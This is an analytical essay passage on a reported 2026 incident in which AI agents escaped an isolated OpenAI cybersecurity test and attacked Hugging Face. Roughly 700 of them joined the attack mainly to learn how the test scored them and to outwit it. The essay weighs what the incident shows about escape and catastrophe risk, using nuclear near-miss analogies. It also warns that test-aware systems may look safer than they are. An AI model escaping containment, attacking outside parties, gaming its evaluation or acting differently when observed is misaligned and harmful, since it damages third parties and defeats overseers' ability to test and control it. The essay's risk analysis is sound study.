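In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an isolated environment during an OpenAI cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it.

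A security engineer would call this an accident rather than a near miss, because the isolation failed completely. Whether it was also a near miss for something much worse depends on what was likely to follow, as it would with an accidental nuclear explosion.

The break-in is good evidence that the chance of agents escaping is not small. It bears directly on Carlsmith's third and fourth steps, because agents took harmful actions that nobody had asked for. It is much weaker evidence about whether an escape would lead to a catastrophe. The agents were working toward a better score, and nothing in the reported findings suggests that they were trying to gain lasting control of anything. Anyone who calls the incident a near miss for a global catastrophe would have to explain what the agents might have done next and why.

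The numbers can also be misleading. Seven hundred agents in one test probably ran on the same model or closely related ones, so treating them as 700 independent incidents would be like treating one faulty chip as several failures because it sent false missile counts to several command posts. Pelopidas's question about nuclear incidents also applies. The safeguards deserve some credit if people detected and stopped the attack, but none if the agents stopped because they had achieved their goal.

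AI researchers have one great advantage over historians of the Cold War: a developer can run the same model through the same test thousands of times, whereas nobody can rerun Petrov's alarm to see how often he would dismiss it. Those runs could eventually provide the kind of data on escapes that NORAD had on false alarms. But the agents at Hugging Face were trying to find out how their test worked. A system that works this out might behave well when it recognises a test and differently in ordinary use, so its test results could make it look safer than it is.
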